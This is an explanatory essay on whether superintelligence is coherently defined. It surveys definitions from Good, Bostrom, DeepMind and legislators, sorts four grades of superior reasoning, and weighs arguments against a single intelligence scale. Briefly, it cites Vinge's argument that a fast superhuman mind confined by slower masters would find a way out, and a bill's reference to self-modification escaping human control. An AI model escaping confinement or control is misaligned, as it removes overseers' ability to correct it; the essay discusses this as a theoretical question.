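# Is superintelligence coherently defined, and could there be reasoning fundamentally superior to ours?

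## What is meant by superintelligence, and what would superior reasoning be?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms human beings at nearly every kind of thinking. The word usually refers to a machine, although an enhanced person or a very large and well-organised group of people would also count if they performed well enough. Computers have long outperformed people at single tasks such as arithmetic, but a superintelligence would also outperform them at engineering, mathematics, planning, persuasion and scientific discovery.

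Discussions of superintelligence often conflate two questions. The first is whether "far better than humans at nearly everything" has a definite meaning. The second is whether a machine might outperform people only because it thinks faster and remembers more, or because it reasons better, perhaps even by a logic superior to the human one. Separating these questions requires a little history and a few terms from logic and the theory of computation.

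### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

In 1951 the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still switch it off (quoted in Wilks, 2019). Turing did not define such a machine, but I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, later did. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine would have to far outperform the cleverest human at each intellectual activity.

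Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) includes this proviso in a long quotation from Good.

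Good made few claims about how such a machine would reason. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought that a theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. He did not predict how later machines, designed by earlier ones, would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His definition covers any machine that achieves the required results, whatever its method.

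Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, divided superintelligence according to how the machine gets its results. He drew the distinction while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He argued that a person confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within some years of their own time. He called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". By "strong superhumanity" he meant something beyond "cranking up the clock speed" of a mind equal to a human one, and he illustrated the gap by asking what a dog's mind would gain from running very fast. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong kind would be like. His description of it is therefore mostly negative, which is awkward because he also held that the best guesses about a world with superhuman machines depend on thinking about the strong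 kind. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

Most writers now start from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, although newer wordings appeared in 2025 and 2026. His 1997 version described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", explicitly including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill, according to an online reference entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a looser version, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

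Good's "all" has become "virtually all", so a machine could count as superintelligent even if humans remained better in a few domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a hypothetical example of a superintelligence that beats humans in all but three of twenty domains. The paper uses "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator is a savant, and so is a program that predicts how proteins fold.

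Bostrom's third chapter divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. His example is an emulation (a computer simulation of a whole human brain) that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

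A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system. Bostrom imagines an Earth with a million times the present population and no better means of communication. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton, about 700,000 such people would be alive on that planet at once. Such a collective does best on problems that people can divide into parts, work on in parallel and check separately.

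Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". No example is known, so he argues by analogy with animals and people. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and trainers have spent years on chimpanzees and dolphins, yet none of these animals has acquired complex language or long-range planning. The difference lies in how the human brain is built. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise a simple tune, which suggests that particular talents depend on particular circuitry, and there may be talents for which no human has the circuitry. A quality superintelligence could be a mind with one extra faculty that added as much to a mind with language as language would add to an ape's.

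*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker: one can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The post treats the collective form more as a means of being faster or better than as a third kind of improvement, which seems right. Bostrom himself argues that any of the forms could in time build the others, so in the long run they can achieve the same things, though at a given moment each is good at different tasks. This equivalence matters for forecasting but doesn't explain what "qualitatively smarter" means, a notion Bostrom concedes is murky. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he is a little more concrete, saying that the "qualitative" advantages of machines would lie in better computational architectures and learning algorithms, and might matter more than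 speed and memory.

### Proofs, procedures and machines

"Better reasoning" could mean many things, and logic provides the terms to distinguish them. An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. "If the river freezes, the ferry stops; the river has frozen; so the ferry has stopped" is valid. "If the river freezes, the ferry stops; the ferry has stopped; so the river has frozen" is invalid, since a broken engine would also stop the ferry. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so both verdicts would be the same if the arguments were about a fuse and a lamp instead.

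Classical logic is the standard account of which inferences are valid, and mathematicians use it by default. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, and none is both. So the statement "Somewhere in the decimals of pi there is a run of a million sevens, or there is no such run" is true, even if we have no way to find out which half is true. Classical logic also allows proof by contradiction, which proves a statement by showing that its denial leads to a contradiction.

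A formal system lets a machine check such reasoning. It has a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for writing new statements. A toy system might have three axioms, "A", "if A then B" and "if B then C", and one rule: from "X" and "if X then Y", write "Y". A proof is a finite list in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. In the toy system, the list "A; if A then B; B; if B then C; C" is a proof of C, and anyone can confirm this without knowing what the letters stand for.

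An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like the long addition taught at school. Logicians call this an "effective" method. One requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), is that the method consist of "a finite number of exact instructions". A clerk with pencil and paper could follow them without any ingenuity.

Turing gave this idea an exact form. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For example, this is a complete table: while the square under the head holds a stroke, move right; at the first blank square, write a stroke and halt. If the machine starts at the left end of a row of three strokes, it leaves four, so it computes "add one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* recounts that Turing devised these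 machines to prove that no general procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the part of classical logic that deals with "all" and "some"), whether it is provable in that logic.

Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine step by step after reading a description of that machine and its input from their tape. Ordinary computers work on this principle, which is why the same device can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet.

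The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the mid-1930s, holds that a Turing machine can work out anything that a step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. Its best support is that quite different attempts to make the notion precise cover exactly the same calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers on the mind often misunderstand the thesis, which is about what a rule-following clerk could calculate. The claim that a Turing machine could also reproduce everything that a brain or any other physical system does goes further and needs its own defence.

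*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) uses these terms to restate Good's definition: a Turing machine is superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain. "Turing machine" is exact here, but "intellectual domain" and "far surpasses" are as vague as they were in 1965. A superintelligence of this sort is a program, so any universal machine could run it, given enough time and memory. An old laptop with unlimited storage would eventually produce every answer that the superintelligence produces, though very slowly.

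### Four grades of superiority

This report sorts the ways in which one reasoner might be superior to another into four grades: more resources, better methods, stronger principles and a different logic. The classification is the report's own and is not used by Good, Vinge or Bostrom. A real machine could combine several grades. The task of proving that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can illustrate all four. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4².

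A program can search for a proof of a given statement by writing out every possible proof in some formal system of arithmetic, shortest first, and stopping when one ends with that statement. If a proof exists, the program will find it, though the search may take billions of years.

More resources means the same reasoning with more speed, memory or copies. A program running on a million processors finds the same proof sooner than on one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several advantages of this kind for machines, including faster processing, larger working memory and the pooling of what many copies learn. Vinge's weak superhumanity also fits this category, as do Bostrom's speed superintelligence and much of his collective superintelligence.

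A reasoner with better methods has better concepts, algorithms, prior assumptions or search habits, but works within the same logic. For example, a good student pictures a square of dots and sees that turning a 2-by-2 square into a 3-by-3 one takes a border of five dots, and that the next border takes seven. Each square exceeds the one before it by the next odd number, because *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1. She can then prove in a few lines that the first *n* odd numbers sum to *n*². She uses the same axioms and rules as a program that lists proofs one by one, but she knows where to look. The architectures and learning algorithms in Bostrom's *Edge* essay fit most naturally in this category.

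Stronger principles are further axioms or rules that prove more, or prove the same things in far fewer steps. The student's argument relies on induction, the principle that if something holds for the first number, and always passes from one number to the next, it holds for all of them. Without induction, the axioms for addition and multiplication still prove every individual case, whether for four odd numbers or four million, but they don't prove the general statement. More speed or cunning wouldn't help, because there is no proof to find. Induction also saves work. Adding the first million odd numbers one by one takes nearly a million steps, but anyone who has the theorem can multiply a million by itself. A machine would surpass people in this way if it had a trustworthy axiom that extended human mathematics as induction extends the axioms for addition and multiplication.

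A different logic has rules of inference that conflict with ours, or that we could not recognise as rules of inference. In a mild case of conflict, a reasoner might reject proof by contradiction. Suppose a proof assumes that a theorem fails for some whole number, takes the smallest such number, derives an absurdity and concludes that the theorem never fails. This reasoner would accept every line except the last and would want another argument. In a more extreme case, a machine would print pages of marks and then state the theorem, and no human would recognise any step in those pages as following from another.

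The grades differ in how far a person could check the machine's work. If the machine has only more resources or better methods, its proof is an ordinary one that a patient person or a simple program can check line by line. If it uses a stronger principle as a new axiom, people can check that the theorem follows from the axiom, but they also need some reason to believe the axiom. If it uses a different logic, the standard for checking is itself in dispute. To call such a logic better than ours, rather than just different, we would need a measure that doesn't assume either logic.

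### Why the two questions need separate answers

Bostrom's phrase "qualitatively smarter" leaves open which of these grades he means. A machine with much better methods would satisfy it, and so might one with stronger principles or a different logic. This ambiguity makes it easy to confuse the question of whether superintelligence is coherently defined with the question of whether any reasoning could be fundamentally superior to ours, but answering one does not answer the other.

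Whether superintelligence is well defined and whether there is a logic superior to the classical one are separate questions. Suppose a committee listed ten thousand tasks and set a pass mark on each, far above the best human score. A machine that passed them all would be superintelligent in a definite sense, even if it used only classical logic, good methods and a great deal of hardware. A proof that there is only one correct logic would therefore not undermine the committee's definition. If logicians did discover a system of inference better than classical logic, they would still not know which domains are "of interest" in Bostrom's definition, or by how much a machine must outperform people to exceed them "greatly". Showing that his definition is vague therefore does not show that machines cannot reason better than we do.

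## How definite are the definitions in use today?

The imaginary committee with its ten thousand tasks reached a definite result only because it made choices that most definitions leave to the reader. A definition that compares superintelligence with people has to specify which people, which tasks, how large a margin, and what tools and how much time those people have.

A claim of superintelligence compares machines with people at nearly every kind of thinking at once. Even for a single task, such as translating Hungarian into English, "machines now translate better than people" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which people, which texts, by what margin and under what working conditions. A machine might beat the median bilingual adult but lose to the best literary translator. It might do better on contracts and worse on poems. Judges might prefer its version in 51 per cent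 of comparisons or in 99. The human translator might have an afternoon and a paper dictionary, or a month, an editor and a translation program.

### What researchers and campaigners specify

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a widely used scale in *Levels of AGI* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with roughly human ability in all areas.) They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, measuring performance in percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They call a system that is superhuman over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, an artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

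Percentiles specify which humans a machine is compared with, but they can't show how far it exceeds the best human. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion is on the same top level as one that never loses to him. A machine slightly better than the best person at everything would therefore be a superintelligence for Morris and colleagues, but not for Bostrom, who requires it to exceed people "greatly".

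The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. They mean a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and of steering events towards a goal. They leave out tasks on which people have little room to improve. This exception is sensible because no machine can do much better than a careful child at noughts and crosses, for example, where perfect play on both sides ends in a draw.

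The most demanding definition in current use comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* defines an AGI as roughly a match for the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas an ASI has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time, or about a year.

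In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to replace such descriptions with numbers by scoring a system on ten axes, including autonomy, planning depth and economic throughput. Each axis has a lower anchor *L*, usually the performance of a good existing system, and an upper anchor *U*, which might be the performance of an expert team. A raw result *r* is converted to (*r* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), and anything above 1 counts as 1. If the baseline system solves 20 problems and the expert team solves 80, a system that solves 50 scores 0.5, while systems that solve 80 and 95 both score 1.

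These axes can therefore show a system catching up with experts, but not how far it has surpassed them. Chojecki informally describes superintelligence as being better than humans at any task, but his formal treatment focuses on how fast a system improves itself. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent on a middle level of his scale that improves fast enough will eventually reach the superintelligent level. Speed of improvement is separate from superiority, however, since a machine could outperform everyone without ever improving again, and a fast improver could start out very weak.

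### Official and legal texts

Lawmakers have used the word very differently from researchers. In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that defines artificial superintelligence. Such a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Because the bill doesn't require a system to exceed human performance, one that DeepMind would call an AGI could qualify as a superintelligence.

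The US government went much further in September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the new term to exactly the technologies that federal law already counts as AI. That law, the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. It includes no comparison with human ability, so a spam filter trained on old mail could plausibly qualify.

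This may change, because the order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to draft a new statutory definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Only Congress could enact the definition, and the order doesn't specify whether the draft will become public. No published draft is mentioned in news coverage up to late November. By then, Trump was saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

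Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Its signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of the board. Neither the passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* nor the summary by Arnold & Porter defines super intelligence. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, so a company could carry them out without deciding whether its model was superintelligent.

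An earlier executive order, from June 2026, also avoids the comparison with people. It creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary government review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 for not addressing superintelligence.

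The table shows how each definition makes the four choices. "Open" means that its wording leaves the matter to the reader.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Margin | Human tools and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" better | Open |
| Bostrom (2014) | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" better | Open |
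| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Open |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any individual | Almost all prediction and steering with room for improvement | Much better | Open |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time | Technology of 2010, ten years |
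| Chojecki, informal wording | "Humans" | Any task | Better | Open |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Humans in general | Most domains or tasks | None: a match is enough | Open |
| Executive Order 14434 | No comparison | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | None | No comparison |
| White House Accord | No definition found | – | – | – |

The last column has the most blanks because only DeepMind specifies what the people may use and how long they have. This is the hardest of the four choices.

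### The moving yardstick

A definition that compares machines with "humans" sets a standard that rises as human tools improve. An engineer with a computer can solve problems that engineers with slide rules could not, and good textbooks let an average student use methods that once took a genius to find.

If a definition compares a machine with people who may use any tool, no machine can count as superintelligent. A superintelligence must score higher on nearly every task than people can with the tools they are allowed. If those tools include the machine itself, people can hand in its answers as their own and score at least as well as it does. By the same reasoning, calculators have never outperformed people at multiplication, because a person holding a calculator multiplies as well as the calculator does. *From AGI to ASI* describes an even more extreme version, in which the machine doesn't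 exist yet and people get the task done by first inventing a superintelligence and then asking it.

DeepMind limits the human group to ten years and 2010 technology so that the group cannot first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem. The researchers hold that tens of thousands of experts could not do this within those limits. That seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim and does not follow from the definition. If it is false, the human group could produce anything that an ASI produces, and the machine's only remaining advantage would be speed.

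Fixing the date also has a drawback. Suppose that in 2040 a machine easily beats the imagined experts of 2010, but ordinary professionals in 2040, using their everyday software, do as well as the machine. It would still pass DeepMind's test. A bar fixed in 2010 measures how far machines have come since then, but as time passes it becomes a worse guide to how they compare with the people of the day.

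*From AGI to ASI* also considers an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. The people may use any tools, including the system itself. In symbols, the best joint score of people and machine, *j*(*t*), must be almost the same as the machine's score alone, *m*(*t*). This definition can be satisfied however much the standard of comparison changes.

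The DeepMind researchers reject this version for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than their own definition, perhaps much higher, because people might still add something useful to machines that are already far into the superhuman range. They also think it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a powerful system, someone would still have to use it to produce results that people find useful and worthwhile.

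Neither reason shows that the alternative is badly defined. A higher bar may suit some purposes, and the worry about obsolescence is mostly about the name. A machine's owners can still decide which questions to ask it even when people add nothing to the quality of its answers. The rejected definition is better for someone who wants to know when human judgement stops improving a machine's work.

### A machine that beats every expert but loses to teams

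Suppose a machine beats the best individual expert at every task on the committee's list, except those with no room for improvement. On a typical task, the best expert scores 60, the machine 90, and a well-run team of 20,000 experts 95. The machine proves theorems that no single mathematician can prove, but it designs a worse airliner than a large aircraft company does. The human experts have no unusual tools.

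This machine meets Good's requirement to surpass "any man however clever", except on tasks that leave no room to improve. It reaches Morris and colleagues' top level and meets the definition from Yudkowsky and Soares, who also compare it with individuals. It fails DeepMind's test because a large team beats it. It also fails the obsolescence test, because the team could ignore the machine's work and still score 95, so people with the machine do better than the machine alone. It meets the cognitive condition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but the bill's other conditions would need checking. The definition of super intelligence in Executive Order 14434 covers both this machine and the spam filter.

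Bostrom's definition and the Future of Life Institute's don't make clear whether a superintelligence must outperform each human individually or all humans working together. Bostrom's earlier wording, about "the best human brains", favours the individual reading, but in 2014 he wrote only of "humans".

The machine's own resources also affect the result. *From AGI to ASI* allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. A program that fails DeepMind's test on one computer might pass it on 20,000, if the copies cooperated well enough to beat the human team. Most definitions specify little about the people's tools and time, and even less about how much hardware the machine may use.

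The definitions also disagree about a machine with the opposite profile, one that performs at the level of a good expert in every field but is never better than the best. No person has anything like that range, and the DeepMind researchers concede that the machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. Morris and colleagues' scale ranks it by its standing on each task, so it stays at the expert level.

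### Vague, ambiguous or contradictory?

These disagreements don't by themselves show that the idea is incoherent. Vagueness and ambiguity make a definition unclear, but only a contradiction would mean that nothing could ever be a superintelligence.

A word is vague if it has unclear borders. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall men from the rest, although a man of two metres is clearly tall and a man of one and a half metres is clearly not. "Greatly", "far" and "virtually all" are vague in the same way. A machine that beat the best people by one per cent on every task would not greatly exceed them, and one that solved in an hour what took them a decade would, but nobody can say where between these cases "greatly" begins to apply.

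A vague definition can still settle clear cases. A pocket calculator, for example, isn't a superintelligence on any reasonable reading of "virtually all". The DeepMind researchers accept vagueness on purpose. They treat intelligence as a continuum, with average success over all computable tasks as the background measure, and require only a significant gap between AGI and ASI. That is precise enough for discussing how technology might develop, but a ban of the kind the Future of Life Institute wants needs a sharper line, because a court would have to decide whether a company had crossed it. Legislators often draw such lines, for instance when they set a voting age, and the word "adult" still has a meaning even though the line may be somewhat arbitrary.

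Ambiguity is a different problem, because an ambiguous word has several meanings, each of which may be precise. The machine that loses to teams clearly outperforms each human but not all humans together, so it isn't a borderline case of outperforming all humans. Specifying the size of the margin more precisely wouldn't help, because the speaker has to say which comparison is meant. The speaker also has to say whether the humans may use tools and whether 20,000 copies count as one machine.

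The US government has added another ambiguity. As Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* points out, a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" might now be about today's chatbots or a hypothetical system more intelligent than any human. A reader could mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Writers can avoid this confusion by saying which they mean, but a mandatory term makes that harder.

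A contradiction would be far more serious, because nothing can fit a contradictory definition, just as nobody can be a married bachelor. Two readings of superintelligence are contradictory. One requires the machine to far surpass people at every task, including noughts and crosses and adding two and two, where people already do as well as possible. Good's "all" and Chojecki's "any task" have this fault if taken literally. The other requires the machine to outperform people who may use the machine itself.

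Both problems are easy to fix by leaving out the tasks that people already do perfectly and not letting the human side use the machine. There is then no contradiction in people scoring 60 on every remaining task and a machine scoring 90, whether or not anyone can build such a machine. The definitions in use are all vague, and several are ambiguous about whom the machine has to beat, but their ordinary readings are not contradictory.

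## Is there one thing called intelligence that a machine could have much more of?

A machine that scores 90 on every task is easy to rank above people who score 60. But many systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and ranking those seems to require a single scale on which strengths can offset weaknesses. Several critics deny that intelligence has such a scale, and some conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

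### The case against a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly complains in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay for Wired, that people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from small animals to geniuses and then to machines. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a squirrel, a gorilla and a parrot by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but other parts of its thinking are weak compared with ours.

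Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He expects machines to surpass people in many of these kinds, but no single machine to do everything better. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, and that a mind built like a Swiss army knife would do many jobs without doing any of them very well.

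The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in 2011 with a parody, *The Betterness Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. In it, someone discovers a grand unified theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, his work habits, his jokes and the theory itself, until he is so much better at everything that he rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" describes what people want and probably doesn't correspond to any one thing that a theory could be about. Hanson thinks that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and making it smarter means improving a wide range of them, which is usually slow work.

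The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the most careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To give a system a single intelligence score, someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure the system on each and combine the results. One reasonable procedure might give a score of 3.56 and an equally reasonable one a very different score, and no fact would determine which was right.

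Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that people don't notice this problem because they mostly compare people with one another. Machines have "strange intelligence", an unfamiliar mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, a mistake no person would make. That doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence in general, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. Similarly, a high IQ score doesn't prove that a language model has the other abilities that may accompany a high score in a person.

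### Winning under every weighting

Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric", so some comparisons give the same answer however one weights the tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* uses such comparisons to defend the word "intelligence". Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler in that he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how machines work. The post compares the word with "strength", which is useful even though it would be a mistake to insist that either Mike Tyson or Arnold Schwarzenegger is objectively stronger.

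One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table gives invented scores for a person and two machines.

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Translating | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Planning | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Diagnosing illness | 72 | 88 | 88 |
| Persuading | 70 | 75 | 40 |

Machine A beats the person by 30, 15, 15, 16 and 5 points on the five scores. Whatever weights a critic uses to average the scores, the machine's overall lead is the average of these five leads with the same weights, so it is between 5 and 30 points.

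Machine B differs only in persuasion, where it loses to the person by 30 points. With equal weights it still wins, by 76.6 to 67.4. If persuasion counts for 60 per cent and the other tasks for 10 per cent each, the person wins by 68.7 to 58.3. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, the question of which is more intelligent overall has no answer until someone chooses the weights.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" falls between these cases. Suppose a machine beats people by 20 points on 99 tasks and loses by 30 on the hundredth. The person has the higher overall score only if that one task counts for more than 40 per cent of the total. Anyone who finds such a weighting absurd can call the machine superior without choosing exact weights.

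Kelly's examples of the squirrel and the octopus therefore show that many pairs of minds can't be ranked, but not that no pair can. His own forecast that no single machine will do everything better than we do makes sense only if "better at everything" has a meaning. His point about trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. A general machine may well lose to specialised machines, but to be a superintelligence it has to beat people. For example, it could lose every chess game to a dedicated program and still beat the human world champion.

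Dominance has its own weakness because it depends on the list of tasks. If we add one task on which the person does better, the machine no longer dominates, and the more finely we divide the tasks, the more likely such a task becomes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds and those of machines have different architectures. They think a broad but uneven machine is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything. But this is a prediction about what engineers will build, and it doesn't make the definition of superintelligence meaningless.

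### Is any method good at everything?

A theorem from machine learning seems to support Kelly's view on trade-offs. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains results he began publishing in the 1990s. They show that every method of learning from examples has the same average performance over all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

To see why, suppose each day is either dry (D) or wet (W), and a forecaster who knows the weather on Monday and Tuesday has to predict Wednesday's. The eight possible sequences are DDD, DDW, DWD, DWW, WDD, WDW, WWD and WWW. A forecaster who always expects Wednesday to match Tuesday is right for DDD, DWW, WDD and WWW. One who always expects a change is right for the other four. No rule can do better, because whatever the weather on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday is dry in one sequence and wet in another, so any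 prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

If all eight sequences of three wet or dry days are equally likely, past weather doesn't help predict the next day's, and the chance of a third dry day after two is still one half. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves more generally that, under this assumption, the examples a learner has seen provide no evidence about those it hasn't.

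It also follows that no learner can dominate another over all possible problems, since a dominant learner would have a higher average. A machine therefore cannot be better than people at learning everything conceivable. The theorem does not apply to tasks such as multiplication, where the question determines the answer and no guess about unseen cases is needed.

The usual reply is that in the real world, not all possibilities are equally likely. If the weather stays the same from Tuesday to Wednesday three times out of four, the first forecaster is right 75 per cent of the time and the second only 25 per cent. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that treating all possibilities as equally likely is the neutral default. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint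 give the exact condition under which all methods of searching for a best solution do equally well on average. The problems must be equally likely, and every reshuffling of a problem's values must also be among them. For a walker looking for the highest point in a district, real hills would have to be no more likely than the same heights scattered at random over the map. They think that classes of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

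Wolpert warns that this reply is incomplete, because showing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't show which method suits them. If the weather usually changed from one day to the next, some sequences would still be more likely than others, but the second forecaster would win. A defender of general learning methods must show that these methods suit the problems that actually occur.

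Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues try to do this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most strings of noughts and ones can barely be shortened, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 or more digits. Real data contain patterns that allow a much shorter description. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, even in fields they weren't designed for. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, as pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned the tables well enough for the researchers to prove a limit on their errors with new cases.

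This is good evidence that one method can work in many fields. It doesn't refute the theorem, and Wolpert would point out that preferring simplicity is an assumption about the world. But everyone who learns from experience makes an assumption of this kind, and a definition of superintelligence covers only "domains of interest", not every conceivable problem. Some formal measures of intelligence explicitly include this assumption by giving simpler tasks more weight.

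### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known AI researchers argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". As one example, he said people are terrible at chess because they can't keep enough possible continuations in memory.

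Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he described human brains as approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

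LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would not matter much if they were, because people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

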